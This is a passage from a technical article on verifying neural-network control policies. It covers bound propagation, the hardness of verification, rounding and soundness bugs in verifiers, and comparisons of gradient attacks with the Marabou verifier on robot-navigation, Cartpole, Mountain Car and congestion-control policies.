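This never exceeds 0.3. The interval bound was 0.7 because it added the first unit's value at $x = 1$ to the second unit's value at $x = 0$, and $x$ can't have both values at once. When a bound like this doesn't settle the query, the solver sets one switch to 0, then to 1, and computes a new bound for each case.

The method depends heavily on how tight the bounds $\ell$ and $u$ are. If we knew only that $z$ lies between −10 and 10 for both units, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 44.6.

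Gurobi, a commercial solver of this kind, answered three of the eight ACAS Xu queries. It answered these quickly, without splitting, and timed out whenever it had to split. Newer tools compute tight limits before calling the solver. Wu and colleagues added such a mode to Marabou because Gurobi and Marabou's own search can do well on different queries. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, has a similar mode for smaller networks.

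### Bound propagation with branch and bound

For most queries, α,β-CROWN computes linear bounds directly, without a solver. Li and colleagues set out the steps. A unit that could be either active or inactive lies between two straight lines:

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - \ell}\,(z - \ell), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The calculation starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's units. For an upper bound, the verifier replaces each positively weighted unit with its upper line and each negatively weighted unit with its lower line. This leaves a linear function of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the replacement until only the inputs remain. It then maximizes the function over the input box by setting each input to the top of its range if its coefficient is positive and to the bottom if it is negative.

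In the one-input example, this gives $0.4x - 0.1$ again, which already proves that every input below 0.25 is safe. It takes about as much computation as one backward pass for a gradient.

Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, and the verifier uses gradient ascent to choose values that make it tight. Gradient steps can get stuck here, as they can in an attack, but a bound from a poor choice of $\alpha$ is still correct, only looser.

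If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier cuts the box in two and bounds each half. Smaller boxes leave fewer units that could be either active or inactive, so the bounds are tighter. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Which input to cut matters a lot. The simplest rule cuts the widest range. A better one usually multiplies each range's width by the size of that input's coefficient in the linear bound and cuts where the product is largest. In the robot's forward-collision query, the front sensor's range is 0.05 wide and the angle's is 1, so this rule cuts the front sensor's range instead of the angle's only if the sensor's coefficient is more than 20 times as large.

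Splitting input ranges works for policies with a handful of inputs, but halving the range of each of the Atari policies' 28,224 inputs would produce $2^{28{,}224}$ boxes. With that many inputs, verifiers usually split on ReLU units instead. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a method for building those splits into the bounds.

### Measuring the unsafe share

A SAT answer includes one violation but doesn't show how many others exist. ProVe, a tool from Corsi and colleagues, estimates what share of the input range is unsafe. It repeatedly splits the range, using the interval bounds from the start of this section, and continues after finding a violation. When the lower bound on a piece is above zero, every input in that piece is a violation, and ProVe adds the piece's size to the unsafe total.

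In the one-input example, five splits at 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and 0.96875 prove that everything up to 0.9375 is safe and everything from 0.96875 up is a violation. The piece in between is undecided, so the unsafe share is between 3.125% and 6.25%. Each further split halves that range around the true value of 3.75%. ProVe keeps splitting until the undecided pieces reach a minimum size, and Corsi and colleagues describe its result as an over-approximation of the unsafe region.

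The computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting the space of the robot's nine inputs into pieces of the same relative size would produce up to $32^9$ pieces, or about 35 trillion, although in practice ProVe can dismiss many large pieces early.

### Why verification can take so long

Katz and colleagues state that deciding a query about a ReLU network is NP-complete. Checking a proposed violation is quick, but no known method finds one, or rules one out, quickly in every case.

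The SAT ReLU test set in the 2026 competition, which turns logic puzzles into networks, shows why verification is hard. Each puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can represent this clause by computing $\max(0,\, c - a - b)$, which is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Further units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1 so that the query can exclude them. The finished query is SAT exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists doubt is possible. The same limit applies to attacks, which stay fast because they may miss a violation.

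Counting violations is harder than deciding whether any exist, and knowing the count also settles that question. Corsi and colleagues report a proof that counting violations is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems whose individual solutions are easy to check. Some tools therefore estimate the unsafe share and attach a probability to the estimate.

These results concern the worst case, and many queries are much easier, but timeouts are common enough to matter. Ladner and colleagues report a run of α,β-CROWN on 60,000 small-disturbance queries about image classifiers trained to be easy to certify. With 1,000 seconds for each query, it failed to finish 2,994, or 5%. Widening the network raised the share of unfinished queries from 6.6% to 14.3% on one task but made no difference on another. Marabou also ran out of time on some queries in the robot study.

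How hard a network is to verify also depends on how it computes its function. The tool Relusplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units could be either active or inactive, which makes verification harder. A gradient attack follows the slope of the function, which hasn't changed, so it should take essentially the same path on both versions.

A policy runs at every time step, which Landers and Doryab give as one reason policies are harder to verify than classifiers. A query about ten consecutive moves of the robot contains ten copies of its network, so it has 320 hidden units instead of 32.

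The alternative is to go one step at a time. The verifier bounds the set of states the system can reach after one step, then uses that set as the starting range for the next. Each query stays small, but the errors can build up. Suppose a controller halves its distance from a target at every step, so that $x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.5x_t$. Interval bounds treat the two copies of $x_t$ as unrelated, so a range of width 1 becomes one of width 1.5. After ten steps the computed range is about 58 wide, while the real one is about 0.001. Linear bounds avoid this error by combining the two terms, but they still overestimate the range somewhat at each step wherever the system is nonlinear. A range that is too wide can never cause the verifier to miss a violation, but it can prevent a proof that a safe controller is safe.

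### What a proof leaves out

Verification is exhaustive only over the inputs in the query. The robot's forward-collision query, for example, requires the two sensors next to the front one to read at least 20 cm. When the robot squarely faces a flat wall 16 cm away, those sensors read about 18.5 cm, so an UNSAT answer doesn't cover this ordinary position. It also doesn't cover a faulty front sensor that reads 0.

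A proof also covers only the property that somebody wrote down. A robot that alternates between left and right turns forever passes every collision query. A property can also forbid behaviour that turns out to be acceptable. Katz and colleagues checked whether ACAS Xu networks never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the intruder is distant and slow, and found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The violations were genuine, but the behaviour later turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. After an earlier turn, they may advise continuing to turn even when the intruder is far away.

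Assumptions about the world can be wrong as well. The forward-collision query is based on the robot moving 5 cm per step. If the real robot sometimes moves 6 cm, an obstacle at 19 cm is also too close, and the proof doesn't cover it. Queries over many steps depend far more on such assumptions. One test set in the competition, cersyve, combines the policy, the equations of motion and the safety limits in a single network. A proof about that network applies to a real machine only as far as the equations describe the machine correctly.

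### Rounding errors

The mathematics behind verifiers uses exact real numbers, but policies run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. On an ordinary computer, $0.1 + 0.2 - 0.3$ gives about $5.6 \times 10^{-17}$ instead of 0. A margin that is zero in exact arithmetic can therefore be positive when the policy runs.

Most verifiers also round their numbers. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Their program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They say this raises confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness.

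Rounding errors are tiny, but people can exploit them. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched a trained network efficiently for inputs that disproved a complete verifier's claims about it. They also designed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give false results. They conclude that a verifier must model rounding accurately or allow for it conservatively. Some tools account for rounding, including PyRAT when it runs on a CPU. A tester can also leave some room for error by asking for a stronger proof than the property needs, for instance that the margin stays below −0.001.

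Rounding also complicates checking a violation. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted violations that missed the stated limits by a small amount. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another was credited with violating it, using an input just outside the range. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within its limits. If the output condition holds only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because an input very close to the boundary may pass the check on one computer and fail it on another.

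### Wrong answers and how to catch them

Ordinary programming bugs have caused larger failures than rounding errors. A false SAT answer is easy to expose, but an UNSAT answer usually comes with no evidence to check, so a false one can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a violation. This happened in the 2023 competition, where Marabou reported proving every property in a set of queries about image transformers. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

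Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built a test for such errors, *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere else. They attacked each network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps for PGD, and kept only the 206 violations that neither attack found. On the two networks where they measured this distance, the violations were on average less than 0.001 from inputs that the network classified correctly.

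If a verifier answers UNSAT on one of these queries, it is wrong. Three well-known tools did so:

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | two of four with average pooling | a shared library assumed that pooling windows never overlap or leave gaps |
| Marabou, 2023 version | one of two with tanh units, both transformers | unknown, possibly its link to Gurobi |

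In their default-style search, which splits on units, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT "proved" all ten false properties on those two average-pooling networks.

The library's developers fixed the bug once they had the test cases. No verifier gave a false proof on fully connected ReLU networks, the type used for the robot's policy, which gives some reason to trust the UNSAT answers in that study.

The verifiers rarely found the hidden violations either. With 100 seconds per query, they mostly returned no answer. On the fully connected networks, no verifier found more than 25% of the violations for the deeper design or 11% for the other. These networks are unusual because Zhou and colleagues trained them specifically to defeat attacks, but the results show that attacks and verifiers can both miss the same violation within a realistic time limit.

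The competition now includes tests of this kind. SAT ReLU has 50 queries with a violation and 50 without, and the answers are known in advance from the puzzles. The contest also includes a version of SoundnessBench. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every query in that year's version had a violation, so an UNSAT answer probably meant a bug. A tool can pass such a test by never answering UNSAT, which is why Zhou and colleagues had mixed in ordinary queries. The scoring also discourages guessing, since a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

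Such checks matter more as verifiers become easier to write. An AI coding assistant wrote most of vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, over two months. Another entrant, SobolBox, returns UNSAT when sampling and optimisation find no violation. Its developer says these results are unsound, so they are closer to failed attacks than to proofs.

The most direct remedy is for the verifier to supply evidence that a separate program can check. Marabou can do this for some queries by recording every split and, for each final case, listing multipliers that combine the linear conditions into a contradiction. In the one-input example, when only the second unit is active, the conditions are $m = -0.1 - x$ and $x \ge 0$. Together they give $m \le -0.1$, which contradicts $m > 0$. A checker only has to redo this arithmetic for each case, which is far simpler than the original search. As of 2024, this mode did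 not work with some of Marabou's features, including its parallel search.

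## Same queries, both methods: 780 robot navigation policies

Amir and colleagues ran a gradient attack, BIM, and a verifier, Marabou, on the same 2,340 collision queries. Marabou found violations on 2,126 of them and BIM on 1,421, a third fewer. How far this gap applies to gradient attacks in general depends on how thorough the BIM search was.

### The policies

Amir and colleagues trained their policies with three algorithms. DDQN (double deep Q-network) is a version of deep Q-learning, the method used to train some of the Atari policies. Reinforce adjusts the network directly, making an action more likely if high rewards followed it. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) also adjusts the policy directly, but it uses a critic to evaluate the actions and limits how much each update can change the policy.

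Each algorithm produced 260 policies, five from each of 52 random seeds. The five policies from a seed differ only in how long they trained. Because they have a lot in common, the 260 policies provide less statistical evidence than 260 separate training runs would.

Policies trained with Reinforce and PPO normally pick actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. After training, Amir and colleagues treated them as deterministic, always choosing the highest-scoring action. A violation therefore shows that the bad action has the highest score, but not how often the random version of the policy would take it.

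The networks were also unusually easy to verify. Earlier work on the same robot used 64 units in each hidden layer and five actions. Amir and colleagues cut these to 16 units and three actions, partly to speed up verification, and found that the policies performed about as well. Gradient attacks are fast on networks of either size, so using the smaller ones favors the verifier in this comparison.

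### The collision queries and the required lead

Each policy faced the three collision queries, for an obstacle straight ahead, 30° to the left and 30° to the right. The left-hand query swaps two ranges in the forward-collision query: the sensor pointing 30° to the left, $x_2$, must read between 0.135 and 0.185, and the front sensor, $x_3$, between 0.2 and 1. The policy breaks the property if FORWARD beats both turns by more than a fixed lead $\gamma$, called the slack:

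$$y_0 - \max(y_1, y_2) > \gamma.$$

The three algorithms produce scores on very different scales, so each needs its own slack, $\gamma$. Amir and colleagues ran 100 episodes per algorithm and recorded how much the top action's score exceeded the runner-up's at about 4,000 steps. They set $\gamma$ to a value larger than 75% of those differences: 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO.

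This threshold is demanding. If PPO's scores are converted into probabilities with a softmax, a lead of 4.821 makes FORWARD about 124 times as likely as either turn. Requiring a minimum lead is common in verification, and here it also makes the algorithms more comparable. But it means that an UNSAT answer is much weaker than a proof that the robot never drives at a close obstacle.

### What each method found

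The same slack applied to both methods.

| Algorithm | Queries | Marabou found a violation | Marabou proved there was none | BIM found a violation | BIM's total as a share of Marabou's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 780 | 765 | 15 | 405 | 53% |
| Reinforce | 780 | 761 | 19 | 671 | 88% |
| PPO | 780 | 600 | 180 | 345 | 58% |
| Total | 2,340 | 2,126 | 214 | 1,421 | 67% |

Marabou settled all of these queries, usually within seconds, so the attack could at best tie. The experiment measures how much one attack misses on easy queries, but it doesn't show which method would do better on queries that the verifier fails to finish.

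BIM found no violation on 919 queries, but only 214 of those were free of violations. A tester who took BIM's failure to find a violation as a sign of safety would have been wrong 77% of the time. For DDQN, BIM found nothing on 375 queries, of which only 15 had no violation, so the tester would have been wrong 96% of the time.

The attack also ranked the algorithms incorrectly. DDQN and Reinforce policies have violations on almost the same number of queries, 765 and 761, but BIM found 405 for DDQN and 671 for Reinforce. Judging by BIM alone, DDQN looks far safer than Reinforce and not much worse than PPO. The share of violations that an attack misses can evidently depend on the training algorithm, even when the network sizes and queries are the same. Zou and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers, where reinforcement learning made gradients less useful to an attacker. Amir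 and colleagues don't explain why DDQN policies were so much harder to attack than Reinforce policies.

### How hard the attack searched

BIM ran once per query, starting at the centre of every range, and took 40 steps of 0.01. In the left-collision query, that starting point has an obstacle 16 cm away on the front left, everything else 60 cm away, and the target at the middle of its angle and distance ranges.

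If the steps are in the same normalised units as the inputs, the attack could not reach the outer tenth at each end of the angle range. In the loop queries, a 30° turn changes the angle by 1/12, so the range from 0 to 1 covers a full circle and each missing tenth covers 36°. If 0 and 1 both mean straight ahead, the attack never tried a target within 36° of straight ahead, where there is the most reason to choose FORWARD. If 0.5 means straight ahead, the attack missed only targets behind the robot, which probably matter much less.

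The paper also leaves out some details that could have changed the count in either direction. It describes the attack's loss only in general terms. A loss that targets only FORWARD's score can also raise the other two scores, so that FORWARD never gains a lead. The paper also doesn't report whether the attack clipped its inputs to the query's ranges, as BIM normally does. Without clipping, the close sensor reading could have risen to a distance at which moving forward is safe, in which case some of the 1,421 successes would not be violations.

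In some of the 705 misses, the attack may also have reached an input where FORWARD won by less than $\gamma$. The robot drives at the obstacle on such an input, but the result still counts as a miss. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. That number would be useful because most of the policies' ordinary decisions are won by less than $\gamma$.

The two methods also had very different amounts of computing time. Each BIM run takes about 36,000 multiplications, so a processor doing a billion multiplications per second, which is slow by modern standards, could run BIM from about 28,000 starts in one second. Marabou usually needed seconds per query, so an equal-time comparison would have given BIM tens of thousands of random starts instead of one.

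Anyone could check how much the extra starts would have helped, because Amir and colleagues have published their code and trained policies. *Artifact for Paper* (2022) is a later package designed to run on a virtual machine. Rerunning all 2,340 queries with 1,000 random starts each would take about 84 billion multiplications, or a few minutes on a laptop. Nobody seems to have published such a rerun, either with restarts or with a stronger loss. Amir, Maayan and colleagues later used stronger attacks, but on different control tasks.

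The 33% shortfall is therefore good evidence that one short attack run from the centre is a poor way to check that a policy has no violations. We can't infer from it what share of the violations, if any, a well-configured attack would miss.

### Loops, which only the verifier checked

Amir and colleagues ran three more Marabou queries for each policy, bringing the total to 4,680. These check whether the robot can get stuck turning on the spot, either in the alternating loop of right and left turns or in a left or right cycle, which is twelve 30° turns in the same direction. After either sequence, the robot faces the way it started. Because the policy is deterministic and nothing around the robot has changed, the robot then repeats the sequence.

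Every sensor reading in these queries is at least 0.2, so the robot always has room to move. As with collisions, a violation requires a minimum lead, but Amir and colleagues divided the slack by the number of steps. For PPO, each turn requires a lead of about 2.4 in an alternating loop but only 0.4 in a twelve-step cycle, so the rates for different properties are not directly comparable.

| Property | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
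|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating loop, share of policies with a violation | 100% | 55.8% | 82.3% |
| Left or right cycle, share of answered queries with a violation | 44.8% | 30.7% | 12.4% |

PPO had the fewest collision violations, but it was much more prone to alternating loops than Reinforce. In the Reinforce policies, 96% of the cycles that Marabou found went to the right. Amir and colleagues saw no such bias with the other two algorithms.

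Marabou usually solved the two-step queries within minutes, but the twelve-step queries, which each contained twelve copies of the network, usually ran for hours. Each query had a 12-hour limit, which 9.6% of the 4,680 queries reached. All of these timeouts were among the 1,560 twelve-step queries, so about 29% of that group were left unsolved.

The cycle rates in the table leave out unanswered queries. For Reinforce, Marabou found 125 violations in 520 queries. If that is 30.7% of the answered queries, Marabou answered about 407 and left about 113 unanswered. The true rate could then be from 24%, if none of the unanswered queries has a violation, to 46%, if all of them do.

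### Writing a loop as a gradient attack

Amir and colleagues gave the loop queries only to the verifier because they consider gradient methods inadequate for checking several steps. But a search over ten free numbers covers the two-step loop, and writing out that search shows where the difficulty is.

Let $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_8$ be the distances to the nearest object in eight directions, 30° apart, from left to right. The seven sensors read $\ell_1$ to $\ell_7$ before the right turn and $\ell_2$ to $\ell_8$ after it. The distance to the target, $d$, stays the same, and the angle to the target, $\theta$, changes by 1/12. The two observations are then

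$$a = (\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_7,\ \theta,\ d), \qquad b = (\ell_2, \ldots, \ell_8,\ \theta + \tfrac{1}{12},\ d),$$

with a minus sign instead if the angle counts the other way.

The policy is stuck if it chooses RIGHT on $a$ and LEFT on $b$. Each choice has its own margin:

$$m_R(a) = y_2(a) - \max(y_0(a), y_1(a)), \qquad m_L(b) = y_1(b) - \max(y_0(b), y_2(b)).$$

The attack maximises the smaller one:

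$$G(\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_8, \theta, d) = \min\big(m_R(a),\, m_L(b)\big).$$

A violation is any point where $G$ exceeds $\gamma/2$. The eight distances and $d$ each range from 0.2 to 1, and $\theta$ ranges from 0 to 11/12, which keeps the second angle at or below 1. Because each variable has fixed bounds, the attack can enforce them by clipping, without penalties or multipliers. Each step takes at most twice as much computation as in a collision query.

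(The upper limit of 11/12 follows from the query as printed, which requires both angles to lie between 0 and 1. It leaves out pairs of headings on either side of the point where the scale jumps from 1 back to 0. An attack could cover these by letting the angle wrap around.)

The difficulty comes from taking the smaller of two margins. Suppose that only two of the ten numbers matter. Raising the first by a small amount $\alpha$ adds $3\alpha$ to the right-turn margin and subtracts $\alpha$ from the left-turn margin. Raising the second by $\alpha$ does the same with the margins swapped. If the right-turn margin is slightly smaller, BIM follows the signs of that margin's slopes, so it raises the first number and lowers the second. The right-turn margin rises by $4\alpha$ and the left-turn margin falls by $4\alpha$. The left-turn margin is now smaller, so the next step exactly reverses this one,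 and the attack keeps alternating between the same two points.

Raising both numbers would have added $2\alpha$ to each margin. The attack can find this change by following the gradient of the sum of the two margins while both are too low. It could also use the gradient itself instead of its signs, so that two successive steps together improve both margins. Amir and colleagues are therefore right if they mean BIM exactly as they ran it, but a small change to the loss or the step removes this obstacle. The search can still get stuck in local maxima, as it can in a one-step query.

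The same approach extends to the twelve-step cycles. A full turn in 30° steps involves only twelve directions, so twelve distances, the target distance and the starting angle determine all twelve observations. The attack therefore has 14 free numbers and maximises the smallest of twelve margins. With so many margins, raising one is more likely to lower another, and nobody has shown how well such an attack would do on these policies.

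Trying it would at least take little compute. A run of 40 steps takes about 430,000 multiplications, so at a billion per second a tester could try about 100 million starts in the 12 hours that Marabou had for each query. Amir and colleagues left the loops out of the comparison, but gradient attacks had the most to offer there, because the roughly 450 queries that timed out are the only ones in the study on which an attack could have found a violation that the verifier didn't.

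### Choosing a policy

The purpose of the study was to pick a good policy from a large pool, so the number of policies with a violation matters more than the number of queries. Marabou found at least one collision violation in 752 of the 780 policies: all 260 from DDQN, 256 from Reinforce and 236 from PPO. Of the remaining 28, the loop queries eliminated all four Reinforce policies and 22 of the 24 PPO policies, so only two policies passed every check.

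BIM would have cleared more policies than formal verification, but the published totals show only that the number could be anywhere from 28 to 306 on the collision queries. A tester can reject a policy after a single violation, so an attack that misses a third of the violations need not miss a third of the policies that have them. If BIM's misses on DDQN policies were independent, it would clear only about 10% of the policies with violations on all three queries. The misses probably cluster, though, because a network that resists the attack on one query may well resist it on the others.

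The 99.7% failure rate also reflects how strict the test is. A policy fails if it makes a sufficiently decisive mistake on a single input anywhere in the ranges. Every policy succeeded in at least 96% of its training episodes, so most of the violations must involve situations that rarely came up in training. Amir and colleagues reproduced some of the bad behaviour on a physical robot, but the counts don't measure how large or how common the dangerous situations are. To rank the 778 policies that failed, a tester needs another measure, such as the unsafe share that ProVe estimates.

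The study also uses verification for tasks that depend on proofs, such as measuring how cautious a policy is. For an obstacle straight ahead, Amir and colleagues used a binary search between 0.18 m and 1 m to find the shortest distance at which the policy would ever choose FORWARD. Each query halves the remaining interval, so about seven queries give the answer to within 1 cm. One of the two surviving policies may move forward once the obstacle is a little over 0.42 m away. The other never does so when the obstacle is closer than 0.88 m, which could stop it from reaching a target near a wall. An attack could have found an example of the bolder policy moving forward, but it could not have proved that the cautious one never does so within 0.88 m.

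Proofs also showed that more training can undo good behaviour. Amir and colleagues searched each family of five policies from the same seed for cases in which a policy provably never entered a left or right cycle but a version with more training did. They found 21 such cases for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO. An engineer who verifies a policy and then trains it further has to verify it again, even if its success rate hasn't changed.

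## Swapping the search method: Cartpole, Mountain Car and congestion control

The robot study compared a verifier with one short attack from one starting point. Amir, Maayan and colleagues tried stronger attacks on three other control tasks. They built a procedure that uses a verifier to choose reliable policies. They then replaced the verifier with a gradient attack, left the rest unchanged, and checked whether the procedure still chose reliable policies.

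### Choosing policies by how much they disagree

Suppose a team trains 16 policies for one task, with the same network design but different random seeds. All of them score well in the training conditions. Some will fail when the conditions change, but the team can't tell which from the training rewards.

Amir, Maayan and colleagues start from the hypothesis that policies that work tend to act alike, while each faulty policy goes wrong in its own way. They call this the Karenina hypothesis, after the first line of Tolstoy's novel. It implies that a policy that disagrees strongly with the others on unfamiliar inputs is suspect, so the tester doesn't have to write a property that defines the wrong action.

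Each policy in the study outputs one number, such as a force. The *pairwise disagreement threshold* of two policies, $N_1$ and $N_2$, is the smallest number that the difference between their outputs never exceeds:

$$\text{PDT}(N_1, N_2) = \max_{x \in \Psi} |N_1(x) - N_2(x)|,$$

where $\Psi$ is the range of unfamiliar inputs. This is a worst-case measure, so a single input can make it large, however rarely that input occurs. A policy's *disagreement score* is the average of its thresholds with all the other policies.

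The procedure removes the policies with the highest scores, recalculates the scores among the rest, and repeats until the scores are nearly equal. Amir, Maayan and colleagues tried three rules for deciding how many to remove in each round. The percentile rule removes the top quarter. The max rule sorts the scores, finds the largest gap between neighbours, and removes every policy above that gap. The combined rule applies whichever of these two removes more policies.

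### Computing a threshold

Amir, Maayan and colleagues find a threshold by binary search, the same method used to measure how cautious a robot policy was. They join the two policies into one network with a shared input, use Marabou to check whether any input makes the outputs differ by at least $\alpha$, and adjust $\alpha$ after each check. Suppose the true threshold is 5.3 and the tester knows it can't exceed 16.

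| $\alpha$ | Answer | The threshold lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | UNSAT | 0 and 8 |
| 4 | SAT | 4 and 8 |
| 6 | UNSAT | 4 and 6 |
| 5 | SAT | 5 and 6 |

The study stopped at a precision of 1 for two of the tasks and 0.5 for the third.

A gradient attack can only raise the lower end of this range. If it finds an input on which the outputs differ by 3.7, the threshold is at least 3.7. If it finds nothing at $\alpha = 4$, a procedure that treats that as UNSAT will place the threshold between 3 and 4, which is too low. Without conditions on the outputs, an attack's estimate can match the verifier's, but can correctly exceed it only by less than the search's precision or where the verifier runs out of time.

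Marabou finished all 48,000 Cartpole queries within 12 hours each and all 10,080 Mountain Car queries within an hour each. It timed out on only 12 of the 24,000 congestion control queries. The Cartpole total is 400 queries per pair of policies, far more than a binary search to a precision of 1 should need, so the runs may have checked a whole grid of thresholds.

### Three tasks and their good and bad policies

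In Cartpole, a policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. In Mountain Car, the policy drives a car out of a valley to a flag. Aurora, a policy for internet congestion control, adjusts how fast a computer sends data based on ten recent sets of measurements of delay and lost packets. Amir, Maayan and colleagues trained one set of Aurora policies on 50-step episodes and another on 400-step episodes.

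The researchers ran every policy in a simulator under unfamiliar conditions to find out which ones actually coped. They counted a policy as good if its average reward reached a fixed level, and as bad otherwise.

| Policies | Inputs | Unfamiliar conditions | Reward needed | Good | Bad | Chance that three random picks are all good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | platform reaches 10 units from the origin, not 2.4 | 250 | 5 | 11 | 2% |
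| Mountain Car | 2 | car starts by moving away from a more distant flag | 90 | 12 | 4 | 39% |
| Aurora, short training | 30 | starts sending at 2 to 8 times the link's capacity, not 0.3 to 1.5 | 99 | 7 | 9 | 6% |
| Aurora, long training | 30 | same as above | 99 | 11 | 5 | 29% |

For at least two of the tasks, the labels don't depend much on the exact cut-off. Bad Cartpole policies usually scored below 100, well short of 250, and the bad Mountain Car policies never reached the flag. But a policy labelled good is only good on average, so it can still fail in some episodes.

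With the verifier, the procedure removed every bad policy from all four sets, whichever rule it used. The percentile rule left three policies in each set. If it had picked them at random, the chance of getting only good policies in all four sets would be about 1 in 7,700. However, the procedure also removed most of the good Mountain Car policies.

Mountain Car is a weak test because most of its policies are good. Amir, Maayan and colleagues therefore reran the procedure on smaller sets with a larger share of bad policies. With four bad policies and two good ones, a random pick is good 33% of the time. Picking from the survivors raised this to 54% with the percentile rule and 63% with either of the other rules. The verifier's thresholds were unchanged, so exact disagreement scores don't guarantee a good choice.

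### Results with a gradient attack

Each set of 16 policies has 120 pairs. Amir, Maayan and colleagues used FGSM, the one-step attack, on Aurora, then tried PGD on the set where FGSM had failed to remove a bad policy. Cartpole and Mountain Car needed constrained PGD, which adds penalties to enforce conditions on the outputs. The table compares each attack's thresholds with the verifier's.

| Policies | Attack | Same threshold | Lower threshold | Attack failed |
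|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, short training | FGSM | 70 | 50 | 0 |
| Aurora, short training | PGD | 104 | 16 | 0 |
| Aurora, long training | FGSM | 111 | 9 | 0 |
| Cartpole | constrained PGD | 56 | 61 | 3 |
| Mountain Car | constrained PGD | 38 | 35 | 47 |

The next table shows whether the procedure, using these thresholds, left only good policies.

| Policies | Attack | Max rule | Combined rule | Percentile rule |
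|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, short training | FGSM | no | yes | yes |
| Aurora, short training | PGD | no | yes | yes |
| Aurora, long training | FGSM | yes | yes | yes |
| Cartpole | constrained PGD | no | no | no |
| Mountain Car | constrained PGD | no | no | no |

*Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, concludes that the attack-based procedure selected poor policies in most cases (8 of 15). These failures were mostly in two tasks. On Aurora, the most realistic task and the one with the most inputs, attacks did as well as the verifier in seven of nine cases.

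Switching from FGSM to PGD cut the number of low thresholds on the briefly trained Aurora policies from 50 to 16. Judging by FGSM alone would have greatly overstated what gradient attacks miss, and a stronger attack than this PGD might miss even less. Amir, Maayan and colleagues describe attacks that start from the centre of the input range, but they don't give the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts.

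As in the robot study, more restarts would have taken little computing time. At a billion multiplications per second, running 1,000 starts of 40 steps each on all 120 pairs would take about half a minute, while a single verifier query could run for up to 12 hours.

Aurora's input ranges may also explain why one step was often enough. Twenty of the 30 inputs have ranges no wider than 0.04. The other ten, which compare packets sent with packets acknowledged, run from 0.7 to 8. If the difference between two policies rises or falls steadily along each input, a single large signed step reaches the corner where they disagree most. FGSM's 111 matches on the longer-trained policies suggest that many pairs behave roughly this way.

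### Why some wrong thresholds did no harm

On the briefly trained Aurora policies, FGSM gave too low a threshold for 50 of the 120 pairs, but two of the three rules still removed every bad policy. PGD corrected 34 of those thresholds, but the third rule still kept a bad policy. The number of exact matches is evidently a poor guide to how well the procedure selects policies.

The procedure only compares policies with one another. If an attack estimated every threshold at exactly 80% of its true value, all the scores would shrink by a fifth, and the rules would remove the same policies in the same order, unless the smaller scores made the procedure stop sooner. Uneven errors can change which policies are removed, and they are especially harmful when an attack underestimates how far a bad policy differs from the rest. Averaging reduces the effect of these errors while many policies remain. With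 16 policies, each score is an average of 15 thresholds, so an estimate that is 15 too low for one pair lowers two scores by only 1 each. When four policies are left, the same error lowers two scores by 5 each.

The max rule is more fragile because it depends on the spacing of the scores. For example, if four policies score 24, 22, 15 and 14, the largest gap is between 22 and 15, so the rule removes the first two. If an attack underestimates the second score as 17, the largest gap is between 24 and 17, and the rule removes only the first policy. The percentile rule removes only the first policy in both cases. A later round may still remove the second policy, but the procedure can stop before then.

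It also matters how clearly the good policies differ from the bad ones. Amir, Maayan and colleagues took the policies that the verifier-based procedure had removed and averaged the thresholds for pairs of good policies and for pairs of bad ones.

| Policies | Average threshold, good pairs | Average threshold, bad pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 4 | 8.44 |
| Mountain Car | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| Aurora, short training | 20.67 | 26.22 |
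| Aurora, long training | 9.32 | 25.3 |

On the longer-trained Aurora policies, bad pairs disagreed nearly three times as much as good pairs, a gap large enough to tolerate sizeable errors in the estimates. On the briefly trained ones, bad pairs disagreed only about a quarter more. On Mountain Car, the difference between bad and good pairs was 0.69, not much more than the search's precision of 0.5.

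### The trouble with output conditions

Cartpole and Mountain Car use a more complicated measure of disagreement. One search finds the largest difference between two policies' outputs on inputs where neither output is negative, and another does the same where neither is positive. The distance between the policies is the smaller of the two results. For example, if two Cartpole policies differ by up to 6 when both push right and by up to 2 when both push left, the distance is 2.

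Amir, Maayan and colleagues chose this measure because good and bad policies may differ in the direction of their actions. For example, a cart at the edge of its platform has to move inwards. But their definition leaves out inputs on which the two policies push in opposite directions, so the measure mainly compares how hard they push when both push in the same direction.

A verifier treats the sign conditions as two more linear constraints. Constrained PGD has to find inputs that satisfy them before it can measure anything, and it did not satisfy both conditions on any of the 47 failed Mountain Car pairs.

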